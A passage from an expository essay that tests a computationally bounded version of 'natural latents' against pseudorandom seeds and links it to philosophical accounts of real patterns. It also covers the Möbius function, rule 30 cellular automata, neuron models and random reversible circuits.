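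- Computational mediation: draw L, then redraw each part separately from its distribution given L, and call the results X₁* and X₂*. No efficient test can distinguish (L, X₁, X₂) from (L, X₁*, X₂*) with an advantage above ε.

Mediation is now easier to satisfy, since the parts only have to look independent. Redundancy is harder, because the latent has to be feasible to compute. In the last example, f(x) is an efficient natural latent, since one can compute it from x and read it off the other part. The string x is not, although x and f(x) determine each other and the original definition treats them as equivalent.

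Parts that are truly independent given L also look independent to a learner with limited computing time, so an ordinary natural latent still qualifies whenever the learner can quickly compute it from each part. The familiar examples meet this condition. One word reveals the topic in the example with animals and tools, and averaging over a chunk of gas gives its temperature.

### The first theorem survives

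"Mediator determines redund" still holds, with a slightly different proof. Suppose L satisfies computational mediation and L′ satisfies efficient redundancy through f₁ and f₂.

1. Consider the test that accepts a pair of parts if f₁(x₁) = f₂(x₂). It is efficient because f₁ and f₂ are. The real parts pass with probability at least 1 − δ.

2. The redrawn parts must then pass with probability at least 1 − δ − ε. Otherwise this test would distinguish them from the real ones by more than computational mediation allows.

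3. Fix a value of L. The redrawn parts are independent, so f₁(X₁*) and f₂(X₂*) are two independent draws. Two independent draws can't match more often than the first one takes its most likely value. If they nearly always match, f₁(X₁*) must nearly always take a single value, which depends only on L. Call it g(L).

4. Given L, the real X₁ has the same distribution as X₁*. So g(L) equals f₁(X₁), except with probability at most δ + ε.

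The repaired theorem measures the remaining uncertainty as a probability of error instead of in bits, as the original did. In Wentworth and Lorell's coin example, the flips are exactly independent given the bias, and the majorities in two batches of 1,000 flips disagree about 1.8 per cent of the time. By the repaired theorem, someone who knows the bias can therefore name the first majority with an error of at most 1.8 per cent. Someone who names the side that the bias favours is wrong about 1.3 per cent of the time.

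If two latents both satisfy the repaired definition, each determines the other up to these errors, as before.

### When the translation is efficient

The function g may be infeasible to compute, as key agreement shows. Two people who have never met exchange messages in public, and both end up with the same secret bit. Let the two parts be their copies of the bit, and let L be the transcript of their messages. Haitner, Nissim and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Two-Party Correlation*, point out that the two people's outputs are always independent given the transcript, because their private coin flips were independent. The transcript is therefore an exact mediator, and the shared bit is redundant, so by the theorem the transcript determines the bit. But if the protocol is secure, no efficient eavesdropper who reads the transcript can guess the bit noticeably better than chance.

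Efficient translation also requires an efficient way to redraw the parts. Suppose two fast programs, R₁ and R₂, each take L and separate coin flips as input and output a part. Suppose also that no efficient test can distinguish (L, R₁(L), R₂(L)) from (L, X₁, X₂) with an advantage above ε. Translation then consists of running R₁ on L and applying f₁ to the result.

The translated value equals f₂(X₂) with probability at least 1 − δ − 2ε. The two simulated parts must give matching values with probability at least 1 − δ − ε, by the same equality test as before. Replacing the second simulated part with the real X₂ lowers the matching rate by at most another ε, because a test that receives L and one version of the second part can run R₁ and check for a match. In key agreement, no such programs can exist, since an eavesdropper could run them.

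Haitner and colleagues use nearly the same argument, and their work is the closest published relative of the repaired definition. They study protocols in which each person outputs a single bit. A "decorrelator" reads the transcript and outputs two probabilities, one for each person's bit. A protocol is uncorrelated if efficient tests have only a small advantage in distinguishing the real outputs from bits drawn independently with those probabilities. An eavesdropper can then guess the likelier value of the first bit, and will be right about as often as the two outputs agree. Such a protocol can't keep a shared bit secret. They also prove that any efficient protocol of this kind is either uncorrelated, for any fixed small advantage, or can be turned into a key-agreement protocol. (Both statements hold for infinitely many sizes, and not necessarily for all of them.)

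Their definition gives the test access to the decorrelator's coin flips. Otherwise, a decorrelator could flip one coin and use it for both bits, so a shared secret would pass as two independent outputs. Requiring R₁ and R₂ to use separate coins prevents this here.

Two earlier treatments also use resampling. *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (2016) informally calls one quantity independent of another if learning the second gives no information about the first that can be extracted efficiently. It formalises only a case where a fast program can produce equivalent samples without being given the second quantity. *calculating natural latents via resampling* uses redrawn parts to compute natural latents, but keeps the original notion of information, which puts no limit on computing time.

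### Agreement between bounded observers

The repair also addresses how to check whether Alice and Bob agree. The original translation theorem requires their distributions over the parts to be the same, which no feasible set of bets can establish. The repaired version requires only that no efficient test distinguishes their distributions with an advantage above some small γ. If Alice's f₁ and f₂ match in her model, they must nearly always match in Bob's too, because checking for a match is an efficient test. The bound on the translation error in Bob's model grows from δ + 2ε to δ + γ + 2ε. Bets can give evidence about γ for any test they think to run, but can't rule out a distinguishing test that nobody has thought of.

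The converse is weaker than in the original. Bob could still use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so a latent that Alice can always translate efficiently must be efficiently computable from each part. This efficient redundancy is sufficient only if Bob's latent allows efficient redrawing, and not every mediator does.

Alice and Bob each model two blocks of F's output. Alice knows the generator, and Bob believes the blocks are coin flips. A constant now mediates in both models. In Alice's model, blocks redrawn separately have unrelated seeds, but no feasible test can distinguish them from two blocks with the same seed, since both pairs look like coin flips. By the theorem, any latent that a fast program can read off each block must take a single value almost all the time. If the two readings always agree and no feasible test has an advantage above 2^−49 in distinguishing F's output from coin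 flips, the chance of any other value is below 2^−47.

The seed remains a perfect mediator, but it fails efficient redundancy. A fast program that recovered the seed from a block would break F, because one could run F on the recovered seed and compare the output with the observed data. Alice and Bob therefore have the same natural latent, a constant. A researcher who finds that a constant is enough in a trained network is correct.

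### The cost of the repair

The redundancy-based accounts are meant to identify summaries that don't depend on who does the summarising. The repaired definition only partly meets that aim, because what counts as "efficient" depends on the observer's computing budget and existing knowledge.

When two ciphertexts share a key and a topic, an observer with unlimited computing time finds both the key and the topic, while a bounded observer without the key finds only a constant. A bounded observer who has the key can decrypt each ciphertext and read its topic. Because this observer already knows the key, the latent is the topic alone, which is the answer most people would want.

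The amount of computing time matters in the same way. For a generator with a 64-bit key and no weakness other than its short key, a machine that tests a trillion keys a second needs up to seven months to find the key from one block. The natural latent is almost exactly a constant for a learner with an hour on that machine, and is the key for a learner with a year. For a generator of fixed size, the definition therefore has to state how much computation f₁, f₂ and the tests may use.

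At some computing budgets, there may be no natural latent. Suppose a flaw in a generator makes the first bits of its two blocks agree for 60 per cent of seeds, and the output has no other detectable pattern. A constant no longer mediates, because a simple test can detect the agreement. But only a constant can be reliably recovered from each block, because the first bits disagree too often and the learner still cannot compute the seed. Under the original definition, the seed would be the natural latent.

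The repaired definition also depends on which fast functions exist, whether or not anybody knows them. The starting time behind the seeds of the three 192-bit elliptic curves was always quick to compute from any one of the seeds, so it was as close to being a natural latent before Claude found the method in 2026 as it was afterwards.

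## Whether a pattern nobody can find is real

Philosophers were arguing about patterns that exist unseen before anyone had defined a natural latent. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asked in what sense beliefs exist. People predict one another very well by assuming that others have beliefs and desires, even if nothing in the brain corresponds neatly to each belief. Dennett argued that beliefs are patterns in behaviour and that such patterns can be real. He therefore needed a test for when a pattern is real, which also applies to seeds.

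### Dennett's test

Dennett illustrates the test with six pictures, each made of 900 dots. One program printed all six by repeating ten black dots and ten white ones, then adding noise. Black bars are visible in five of the pictures, but the sixth has too much noise to see them.

Copying a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the noise is light, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the plain copy, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". In the sixth picture, the list of exceptions is so long that mentioning the bars saves nothing. The bars are therefore not a real pattern there, even though the program started from them.

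The seed passes this test. Copying out the two blocks of F takes 2,048 bits, and describing them takes 128 bits plus F's code. Dennett would count the code, since he rejects schemes that give each picture a name and send only the name. A general scheme of that kind would need a name for every possible picture. If the code takes about a thousand bits, as RC4's does, the description still saves about 900 bits for the two blocks and almost all the bits for the million-bit string.

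In a footnote, Dennett says that a computer's "random number generator" is misnamed, because anyone who receives a description of it can reproduce the same endless series. He doesn't ask whether someone who receives only the series could find the description. The noise in the sixth picture was pseudorandom, so a large enough picture made in the same way would have a short exact description, consisting of the program and its starting number. By Dennett's test, that picture would contain a real pattern, though not the bars.

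In other passages, Dennett leaves less room for hidden patterns. He finds the phrase "indiscernible pattern" close to self-contradictory, because a pattern is by definition something that could be recognised. He seems to mean recognisable in principle, by somebody. Rewriting the dots as hexadecimal digits would hide the bars from most people, and creatures with other senses might notice patterns that humans miss. He compares someone searching for the right way to look at data to a cryptographer with a new ciphertext, who may find the pattern with enough luck or cleverness.

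That comparison fits the NIST elliptic-curve seeds, which stayed unexplained until Claude guessed the right kind of generator. It doesn't fit a secure generator, because an observer who knows F already knows how to look at the blocks but still has 2^128 seeds to try.

Dennett also uses betting as a sign that a pattern is real. Jones and Brown see different patterns in the same noisy data and bet on what comes next. Brown's pattern is more accurate, but Jones's takes less work to apply, so Jones can make more bets and may earn just as much. If both patterns are real, both people get rich. By this standard the seed is real for Dana, who holds it, but it is no use to Alice, who knows only that it exists. Dennett can move easily between short description and successful betting as standards because a short description usually helps people predict. A hidden seed is a short description that doesn't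 help Alice predict. Dennett does consider how much computing a pattern requires, but only as a reason to use one pattern rather than another, not as something that affects which patterns exist.

Dennett's test also concerns one particular string. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of a collection of his essays, points out that the problem changes if the aim is to reproduce the statistics of a source. Randomness is then very easy to compress, since a model of coin tossing only has to toss a coin. A coin is also an excellent model of F for a bounded observer, because no feasible test can distinguish the coin's output from F's. The seed is better than the coin only for someone who wants to reproduce these particular blocks.

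### A physically possible observer

In *Every Thing Must Go* (2007), Ladyman and Ross extended Dennett's idea to everything science describes. In *Episode 33* of the Preposterous Universe podcast, Ladyman summarised their view as "to be is to be a real pattern", where real patterns are roughly whatever one has to talk about to capture information about the world.

Ladyman and Ross define a real pattern more strictly than Dennett does. The pattern must be projectible, meaning it supports predictions about cases nobody has observed. It must also encode some data more economically than a plain copy does, and there must be no simpler real pattern from which a physically possible device could reproduce that data. *Real patterns and indispensability* (Suñé and Martínez, 2021) explains that one thing projects another if the second can be calculated from the first, as a planet's future position can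 be calculated from present positions and the law of gravity. It also explains that Ladyman and Ross measure economy by logical depth, the number of steps the shortest program for a string takes to print it.

The seed meets these conditions. It predicts block 3 and every later block. It is a random string, so the shortest program for it simply prints it, while the shortest program for the blocks has to run F. For nearly all seeds, nothing much simpler than the seed determines the blocks.

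Ladyman and Ross also require that the predictions be possible from "a perspective that physics tells us could be physically occupied" (quoted in McAllister (2026), *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*). Dana occupies such a perspective, and she only had to write the seed down to do so. On this reading, the seed is a real pattern however long it is.

A stricter reading would require the observer to start from the blocks alone. Even then a 128-bit seed would pass, because finding it is physically possible, though not feasible. At room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. If testing a seed means erasing ten thousand bits, testing all 2^128 takes at least about 10^22 joules. That is about sixteen years of the world's present energy use, or what the Sun gives off in about 26 millionths of a second. To finish within a year, the search would need eleven billion times as many machines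 as the billion imagined earlier, which nobody will build even though it is physically possible.

If trial and error were the best attack, a thousand-bit seed would fail the stricter reading, because a computer made from all the matter in the observable universe could not finish the search. The short seed would then count as real and the long one would not, although no person or machine that has to choose a concept to think with could find either.

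### Objections to both tests

Suñé and Martínez show that some useless patterns meet Ladyman and Ross's definition. They imagine a 1,200-megabyte file containing the same random 600-megabyte string twice. The first 200 megabytes of the string count as a real pattern in the file, as they should. But those 200 megabytes plus 200 megabytes of unrelated noise also count as one. This 400-megabyte string still carries information about the file, and no shorter string can reproduce the whole file, because that takes at least 600 megabytes.

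The same trick works on seeds. The first 64 bits of s followed by 40 random bits would count as a real pattern in the two blocks. Suñé and Martínez's repair excludes a pattern Q if there is a simpler pattern P for which

K(D|P, Q) = K(D|P),

where K(D|P) is the length of the shortest program that prints the data D when given P. In other words, Q adds nothing for someone who already has P. The padded half-seed fails because the 64 good bits do the same work alone. The full seed survives, because for nearly all seeds no simpler string can replace it. Like the programs version of natural latents, this definition puts no limit on running time, so it makes no difference how well the seed is hidden.

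Suñé and Martínez concede that anyone can make a random string "real" by writing it down twice and calling the result a dataset. They conclude that only data from actual research should count, but leave open what qualifies. Engineers study real encrypted traffic every day, so a defender would have trouble excluding F's blocks as artificial. The exclusion would also depend on where the data came from rather than on whether anyone can find the pattern.

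McAllister rejects both tests. He objects that Ladyman and Ross rely on physics to decide which patterns are real, when the patterns were supposed to be the evidence for what physics says exists. Against Dennett, he argues that how much a pattern shortens a description depends on the noise around it, which has nothing to do with the pattern itself.

Seeds show this dependence. Suppose noise flips 30 per cent of the bits in each block of F, and F's code is known. Listing the flipped bits in one block takes about 902 bits, so the list and the seed together take 1,030, slightly more than the 1,024 needed to copy the block. For both blocks, they take about 1,933 bits instead of 2,048. By Dennett's test, the seed is therefore a real pattern in the pair but in neither block alone. This difference is less arbitrary than McAllister's argument suggests, because with that much noise one block carries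 at most about 122 bits of information about the seed, too few to determine all 128. The redundancy condition fails at about the point where the description stops being shorter than a copy.

McAllister concludes that all patterns are real. Any dataset can be written as the sum of any string of the same length and some remainder. He argues that since the world caused all of the data, something in the world must have caused each component. Oceanographers do find several patterns in a single map of sea heights, including a bulge from the Earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller variations from tides and currents.

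The one-time pad suggests that not every such sum is evidence of a cause. The ciphertext WNAIW is the sum of RIVER and one key, and also the sum of WATER and another. If somebody encrypted RIVER, nothing in the world seems to have caused the WATER component. Under McAllister's view, the seed's output would be real, but every wrong seed's output, with a suitable remainder, would be just as real, so calling an output real would not help us choose a summary.

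In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman adds a requirement from scientific practice. Scientists accept that something exists when different kinds of measurement agree on it, as several independent methods of counting atoms did in the early twentieth century. The seed can meet this standard while a computer still has it in memory, because an engineer could read it from the chip and check it against the blocks. Once every copy is deleted, the blocks are unchanged, but they are the only evidence left, and there is no practical way to find their pattern.

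In the symposium *Protecting rainforest realism* (Stanford, Humphreys and colleagues, 2010), Kyle Stanford made a broader objection to Ladyman and Ross's book. He argued that they need "structure" to survive changes of theory and explain successful predictions, among other things, and that no single kind of structure does all of these. The term "natural latent" has a similar problem. It is supposed to capture both what the parts of a system share and what different minds will converge on, but these differ for F's blocks.

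### What proponents have said about computing cost

Wentworth and Lorell's theorems don't account for how much computation a mind needs, but some informal defences of natural abstractions, the broader idea behind natural latents, do. One defender, replying to a sceptic online, said that a mind could manage without natural abstractions, but it might have to simulate the world in quantum detail, which takes exponentially more computation, learn from enormous amounts of data, or use abstractions that don't fit the world and make mistakes. On this view, reasoning correctly without excessive computation or data requires natural abstractions, so nearly all highly capable systems should end up using them.

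This works well for temperature, which is easy to measure and use. The seed is also easy to use, since Dana can predict a whole block with one run of F, but finding it takes an infeasible amount of computation. Everyone else reasons with the least computation by ignoring the seed, and no bet they can compute will show that they are wrong. If every natural latent counts as a natural abstraction, the defender's claim is false for F's blocks. It could be true if "natural abstraction" covered only summaries that take little computation to find.

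Abstractions might also depend on what the observer cares about. Martín Soto asked Wentworth whether pressure would still be a natural summary of a gas for someone who cared only about the position of one particle. Wentworth replied that observers can't freely choose what to track, because the precision of their observations limits what they can distinguish. With that limit, chaos means that only the pressure, volume and temperature help to predict where the particle will be much later. Nothing helps to predict fine enough details of its position, and for those the observer needs no abstraction.

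Wentworth agreed with Soto that natural abstractions depend on an observer's senses, but expected general intelligence to reduce the differences, because people build instruments and learn new concepts when they need them. Wentworth claimed that humans, and the kind of AI that matters most, could pick up basically any natural abstraction if they had to. The seed of a secure pseudorandom generator is an exception, if it counts as a natural abstraction.

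These replies mostly concern limits on measurement. *The Plan*, a 2025 update on the research programme, explains the gas example the same way. Each collision multiplies any uncertainty about the molecules' velocities, and even a superintelligence would start with some. But someone who holds both blocks of F has exact and complete data, so better instruments would not help.

Soto lists computing power among the reasons different observers find different concepts useful. As one remedy, Soto considers calling a summary natural if it works well for most observers on average. The seed would fail that test if nearly all observers did not have the seed. Soto adds that the right average would be hard to choose, and that the definition would be of little use if observers differed widely.

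### Does the seed count against the accounts?

No proponent appears to have answered this question for a pseudorandom seed. The three answers here are constructed from the positions above, and none should be attributed to Wentworth, Lorell or Soto.

The seed may not be a problem for the theorems, because they apply to whatever probability distribution an agent holds. If agents count as agreeing whenever they offer roughly the same odds, as in *Why Care About Natural Latents?*, then a bounded agent assigns F's blocks the same distribution as coin flips, and that distribution contains no seed.

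This answer is right about the theorem, but it doesn't fit Alice's case. She knows F, so her beliefs imply a distribution in which the seed is the natural latent. Avoiding that result requires replacing what her beliefs imply with the odds she can compute. Wentworth and Lorell's ideal reasoners have no gap between the two, so this defense of the theory changes the kind of agent it describes. Even then, the original redundancy condition would count information that nobody can extract, as it did with the one-way permutation.

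One could instead say that the seed does count against the accounts, because they were meant to identify the summaries that any capable mind would reach. Wentworth states that ambition when he claims that people can pick up any natural abstraction they need. For F's blocks, the definition picks out a summary that no bounded mind reaches from the data, and the summary that bounded minds do agree on is a constant.

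The theorems still hold despite this objection, but the definition no longer predicts which concepts minds will use. How serious this is depends on how often hidden structure arises without anyone designing it.

A compromise would be to require that a natural summary be easy to extract as well as redundant. The added requirement agrees with the defence based on ease of computation. Redundancy is still necessary, because anything a fast program can read off each part is also determined by each part.

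But adding this requirement to the original definition would leave F's blocks with no natural latent. The seed would fail because nobody can extract it, and a constant would fail because it doesn't account for the 128 bits the blocks share. The definition therefore has to relax mediation as well, as the repaired version does.

With that change, the compromise is the strongest of the three answers, because it keeps a version of the theorem and gives the summary that bounded observers reach. But it makes naturalness depend partly on how much an observer can compute. Dennett accepted something similar. He thought that two people could find different but equally real patterns in the same data and choose between them on practical grounds. Ladyman and Ross wrote their stricter definition partly to avoid making reality depend on how much noise an observer will tolerate. Proponents of redundancy-based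 accounts who want the same independence from the observer would have to show that minds with very different computing power mostly extract the same summaries. No definition can guarantee that, because it depends on what kinds of data the world produces.

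## Prime factors, cellular automata and random circuits

If hidden structure appeared only in systems built to hide it, a defender of the redundancy-based accounts could dismiss it as a product of engineering. Several mathematical systems that nobody built to hide anything also look random to observers with limited computing power. But a counterexample also needs an unknown quantity that each part of the data determines, and in most of these systems that quantity is missing or easy to find.

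### The Möbius function

The Möbius function, written μ(n), depends only on the prime factors of n. If some prime divides n more than once, μ(n) is 0. Otherwise, μ(n) is 1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The number 1 has no prime factors, so μ(1) = 1.

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
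| μ(n) | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The 1s and −1s nearly cancel. The first twelve values add up to −2, the first thousand to 2 and the first million to 212. About 61 per cent of whole numbers have no repeated prime factor. If coin flips chose the signs for those numbers, the sum of the first million values would typically be about 780 away from zero.

The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the sums always stay near this square-root size. More exactly, for every ε > 0, the sum of the first N values never exceeds some constant times N^(1/2 + ε) in either direction. Levent Alpöge released a proof on 20 November 2026, which he found with Anthropic's Claude, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The next day, the Lean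 and Mathlib communities certified both the proof and the statement it proves in a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which controls sums of μ over numbers that leave a given remainder when divided by a fixed number, such as those that end in 7.

The sums therefore behave much like sums of coin flips, but the sequence has obvious patterns. Every fourth value is 0, because every fourth number is a multiple of 2². Doubling an odd number adds one prime factor, so μ(2m) = −μ(m) when m is odd. Someone with a list of the first million values can fill in half of the next million without factoring anything.

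Finding μ for a single large number is much harder. The known general method is to factor the number, which is infeasible for products of two primes as large as those in today's RSA keys. The Möbius function's rule is public but can be infeasible to run, whereas a seeded generator runs quickly for anyone who has its secret seed.

### Circuits that cannot predict it

Nobody has proved that computing μ is hard for every fast program. *On (Not) Computing the Möbius Function Using Bounded Depth Circuits* (Green, 2011) proves something stronger than hardness for a much weaker kind of observer, without unproved assumptions. These observers are circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates that receive the n binary digits of a number x. An AND or OR gate may have any number of inputs. The circuit may have up to n^d gates in total, with at most d gates on any path, where d stays fixed as n grows.

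Suppose such a circuit outputs F(x), which is always 1 or −1, as its guess at μ(x). Green showed that, averaged over all x below 2ⁿ, the product μ(x)F(x) is at most a constant times

exp(d log n − c·n^(1/(6d))),

where c is a positive constant. For any fixed d this shrinks to zero, so the circuit's guesses are eventually no better than chance.

The proof writes both functions as weighted sums of parities, which is possible for any function of the digits. A parity function outputs 1 if an even number of the digits in a chosen set are 1s, and −1 otherwise. The average of μ(x)F(x) is then the sum, over all parities, of μ's weight times F's weight. Linial, Mansour and Nisan had already shown that a constant-depth circuit has almost all its weight on parities of a few digits. Green showed that μ has almost no weight on those parities, because its weight on a parity of k digits is at most a constant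 times k·exp(−c√n/k).

Green proved this bound using the fact that each binary digit of x switches between 0 and 1 at regular intervals as x increases. A parity of a few digits is therefore close to a combination of waves. If μ correlated strongly with the parity, it would also correlate with one of those waves, and results from number theory rule that out. The bound is useful only for sets of up to about √n/log n digits. Green noted that the generalised Riemann hypothesis would extend it to about n/log n digits. Jean Bourgain then covered sets of every size without using the hypothesis.

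Constant-depth circuits are so limited that they can't work out whether a long string has an odd number of 1s, since all the weight of that function is on the parity of the whole string. Lack of correlation is also a weaker property than looking random. For example, a constant-depth circuit can check whether the last two binary digits of x are both 0. If they are, x is a multiple of 4 and μ(x) is 0.

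*Möbius-Pseudorandomness for Algebraic Circuits* (Kalai, Kumar and Volk, 2026) reports that Bourgain later proved that μ is uncorrelated with every monotone function, meaning one whose output never falls when an input digit changes from 0 to 1. It proves the same for whether certain polynomials in the digits are odd or even, including the determinant, the permanent and any polynomial that a circuit can compute with few enough multiplications. The question is still open for constant-depth circuits that can also count modulo a fixed prime.

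The strongest conjecture they discuss is that μ is uncorrelated with every function computable in polynomial time. If this is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can factor whole numbers, because such an algorithm could compute μ exactly. Peter Sarnak, who raised the question, expected the conjecture to be false because he believed efficient factoring algorithms exist.

The Möbius function isn't a counterexample to the redundancy-based accounts, because the sequence has zero entropy and the only natural latent over any two stretches is a constant. A secret starting point would add uncertainty. If somebody picks a random 128-bit number s and publishes the next 200,000 values of μ in two halves, each half almost certainly determines s, which makes s a natural latent.

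But s is easy to find. The multiples of 4 appear as zeros four places apart, and their position gives the remainder when s is divided by 4. Zeros nine places apart give the remainder for 9, and the same method works for the square of every prime up to 53. The product of those sixteen squares is larger than 2^128, so a standard calculation recovers s from the sixteen remainders.

This shortcut would fail for the Liouville function, a variant of μ that counts repeated prime factors and is never 0. Green's theorem also holds for that function, but it does not cover recovering a starting point from a list of values. With either function, somebody still has to choose s and keep it secret.

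### Rule 30

A cellular automaton is a row of cells that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends only on itself and its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules. Rule 30 is

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right).

Starting from a single 1, with 0s everywhere else, it gives these rows:

```
          1
        1 1 1
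      1 1 0 0 1
    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
1 1 0 1 1 1 1 0 1 1 1
```

The left edge stays regular, but the middle column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, shows no obvious pattern however long the automaton runs. In 1985 Stephen Wolfram proposed rule 30 as both a model of how randomness arises in nature and a way to encrypt messages. In the cipher, the cells form a ring, the secret key is the starting row, and one column supplies the pseudorandom bits.

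Cellular automata were also used to test computer chips. Spencer (2013), in *Cellular Automata in Cryptographic Random Generators*, recounts that engineers in the late 1980s compared them with the shift registers that produced random test patterns inside chips, and found that the automata tested the chips more thoroughly and cost less. A test pattern only has to exercise the chip as well as random input would, so this success doesn't show that the automata could withstand people trying to find a cipher's key.

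Rule 30's formula makes finding the key easier, because XOR can be undone. Anyone who knows a cell's new value, its old value and the old value of its right neighbour can calculate its left neighbour:

left = new XOR (centre OR right).

In 1991, Willi Meier and Othmar Staffelbach published an attack that uses this. The attacker has seen the middle column and follows three steps, which Spencer outlines.

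1. Guess the right half of the starting row.
2. Use the guess and the middle column to calculate later cells on the right. Each new row reaches one cell less far, so the known cells form a triangle.
3. Use the formula to calculate the column to the left of the middle, then the next one, and so on, until the left half of the starting row is complete.

The attacker can then run the automaton forwards and compare the result with more bits from the middle column. The attacker only has to guess half the key, so a key of 128 cells takes at most 2^64 guesses, the same as a 64-bit seed. Many guesses also lead to the same result, because a cell's right neighbour has no effect on it when the cell is 1.

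A large enough ring would still make this attack impractical. But Spencer found little evidence that anyone could prove such ciphers secure, even under generous assumptions, and then designed a more complicated automaton that is NP-hard to invert. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so typical keys might still be easy to find.

Rule 30 with a secret starting row resembles the chained generator that Barak describes. The state of the ring halfway through is probably an approximate natural latent over two long stretches of the middle column. It is not known whether a large ring hides that state from every bounded observer. Nothing is hidden from an observer who sees whole rows. Such an observer can usually work out the rule from two successive rows, and can easily run it backwards too. The observer tries the four possible values of two adjacent cells in the previous row and uses the formula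 to compute the rest of the ring.

### What networks learn from cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to test their measures of structure and unpredictability. They trained language models to predict what a random row of 64 cells would become after 48 steps, using 100 million tokens of data for each of three rules.

Under rule 15, each cell becomes the opposite of its left neighbour, so after 48 steps the original row has moved 48 places to the right. The networks learned this quickly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity (the length of the best time-limited model) were low. With rule 30, the networks made no progress, so the entropy was as high as possible and the epiplexity was close to zero. With rule 54, the networks improved slowly throughout training, which gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity.

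The formulas for rules 30 and 54 are almost the same:

- rule 30: new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)
- rule 54: new cell = centre XOR (left OR right)

Exchanging the roles of two cells turned data from which the networks learned almost nothing into data from which they learned a lot.

Rule 30's structure was hidden from these networks at the amount of training they received, but other bounded observers could find it. Running 48 steps on 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates, and a program that tried all 256 rules for every number of steps up to 100 would have 25,600 combinations to check. For an observer with enough time to run the right combination, the best model is a very short program that predicts every cell.

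In a second experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for eight steps on rows of various lengths and trained networks to predict in both directions. The networks reached the theoretical optimum when predicting forwards but always fell short of it when predicting backwards. Eight steps of rule 30 are easy to undo when the whole final row is known, although Finzi and colleagues describe the rule as believed to be one-way. Each row has at most four possible predecessors, so working back eight steps takes at most 87,380 passes along the row. Spencer also gives an algorithm for inverting certain rules on a ring. The experiment therefore shows a difference in what the networks learned, but not that the backward problem is infeasible.

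In a third experiment, the networks did seem to use brute force. The researchers ran rule 30 for four steps on 32 cells, but hid the first h cells of the starting row from the network. The best possible prediction of the final row then leaves h bits of uncertainty. The networks reached this limit, but the computation they needed grew exponentially with h, as one would expect if a network tried all 2^h possible values of the hidden cells and discarded those that conflicted with the cells it had already seen. Epiplexity rose when the researchers hid a few cells. To predict the data, a network has to work backwards, which the program that produced the data never had to do.

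The fourth experiment bears on whether minds with different amounts of computing power find the same summaries. Rule 54 produces gliders, small patterns that travel along the row and change in predictable ways when they collide. Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that first wrote out the rows in between. At low computing budgets, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose with the budget, probably because it was learning about more kinds of glider and collision. Above a certain budget, the second network suddenly did better and epiplexity dropped sharply. This network had probably learned the rule itself and was applying it step by step.

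If that interpretation is right, the weaker learner summarised the data with gliders, and the stronger one used a short exact rule that made gliders unnecessary. This is limited evidence against the hope that learners with very different computing power will extract the same summaries, because it comes from one artificial system whose exact rule could be learned. Finzi and colleagues expect that extra computation will usually reveal more structure in natural data.

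### A simple model of neurons

Recordings of electrical activity in a healthy brain usually look irregular. In *Brains and pseudorandom generators*, Chvátal, Goldsmith and Yang asked whether a standard neuron model from 1943 could be a pseudorandom generator. Each of the model's n neurons is either on or off. At each step, a neuron adds up fixed weights for the neurons that are on, and switches on if the total reaches its threshold. The starting state is the seed, and the output lists every neuron's state at every step.

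They found an efficient test that recognises this output. It takes one neuron and sorts the network's states by whether that neuron was on or off at the next step. If each state is a point in n dimensions, the neuron's weights and threshold define a flat boundary between the two groups. Linear programming, a standard method for solving systems of linear inequalities, can quickly determine whether such a boundary exists.

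The test checks whether some fixed set of weights and a threshold could produce a neuron's outputs from the network's successive states. For a network of n neurons, random bits almost never pass once there are noticeably more than 2n states. With 100 neurons and 300 states, or about 30,000 bits of output, the chance is below one in ten million. Chvátal and colleagues prove that the test works whenever the output is longer than 2n² bits by some fixed percentage. If the observer can restart the same network from many random states, n + 1 bits from each run are enough.

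The test requires the state of every neuron. Neurons of this kind can act as AND, OR and NOT gates, so a large network could compute F internally, with only the result appearing in its output neurons. An observer who saw only the output neurons would be in the same position as one who sees F's blocks. Hiding part of the state also matters for rule 30, where the starting row is easy to recover from a complete later row but harder from a single column.

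### Random reversible circuits

Random circuits come closest to showing that hidden structure could be common. A reversible three-bit gate turns three bits into three bits, and different inputs always give different outputs. Since three bits have eight possible values, there are 8! = 40,320 such gates. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes a circuit with 3n wires and n² layers. Each layer randomly sorts the wires into groups of three and applies a randomly chosen gate to each group.

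Suppose two inputs to such a circuit differ on a single wire. The gate on that wire receives two different triples and must output two different triples. A random gate makes all seven possible differences equally likely, so on average the outputs differ in 12/7, or about 1.7, places. Each of those differences usually enters a separate gate in the next layer and spreads again. With 384 wires, the two strings differ in roughly 30 per cent of places after ten layers and 49 per cent after fourteen, close to the 50 per cent expected of unrelated strings. Claudio Chamon, Eduardo Mucciolo and Andrei Ruckenstein have compared scrambling in ciphers with the spread of a small disturbance through a physical system of many particles.

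A circuit that scrambles well for two inputs might still show a pattern across three or more. Mathematicians ask how many gates it takes before the outputs for any k different inputs look almost exactly like k different strings drawn at random. Timothy Gowers proved in 1996 that the number needed grows only polynomially with k and the number of wires. William He and Ryan O'Donnell improved the bound in 2024. These results hold even against observers with unlimited computing time, as long as they see no more than k outputs.

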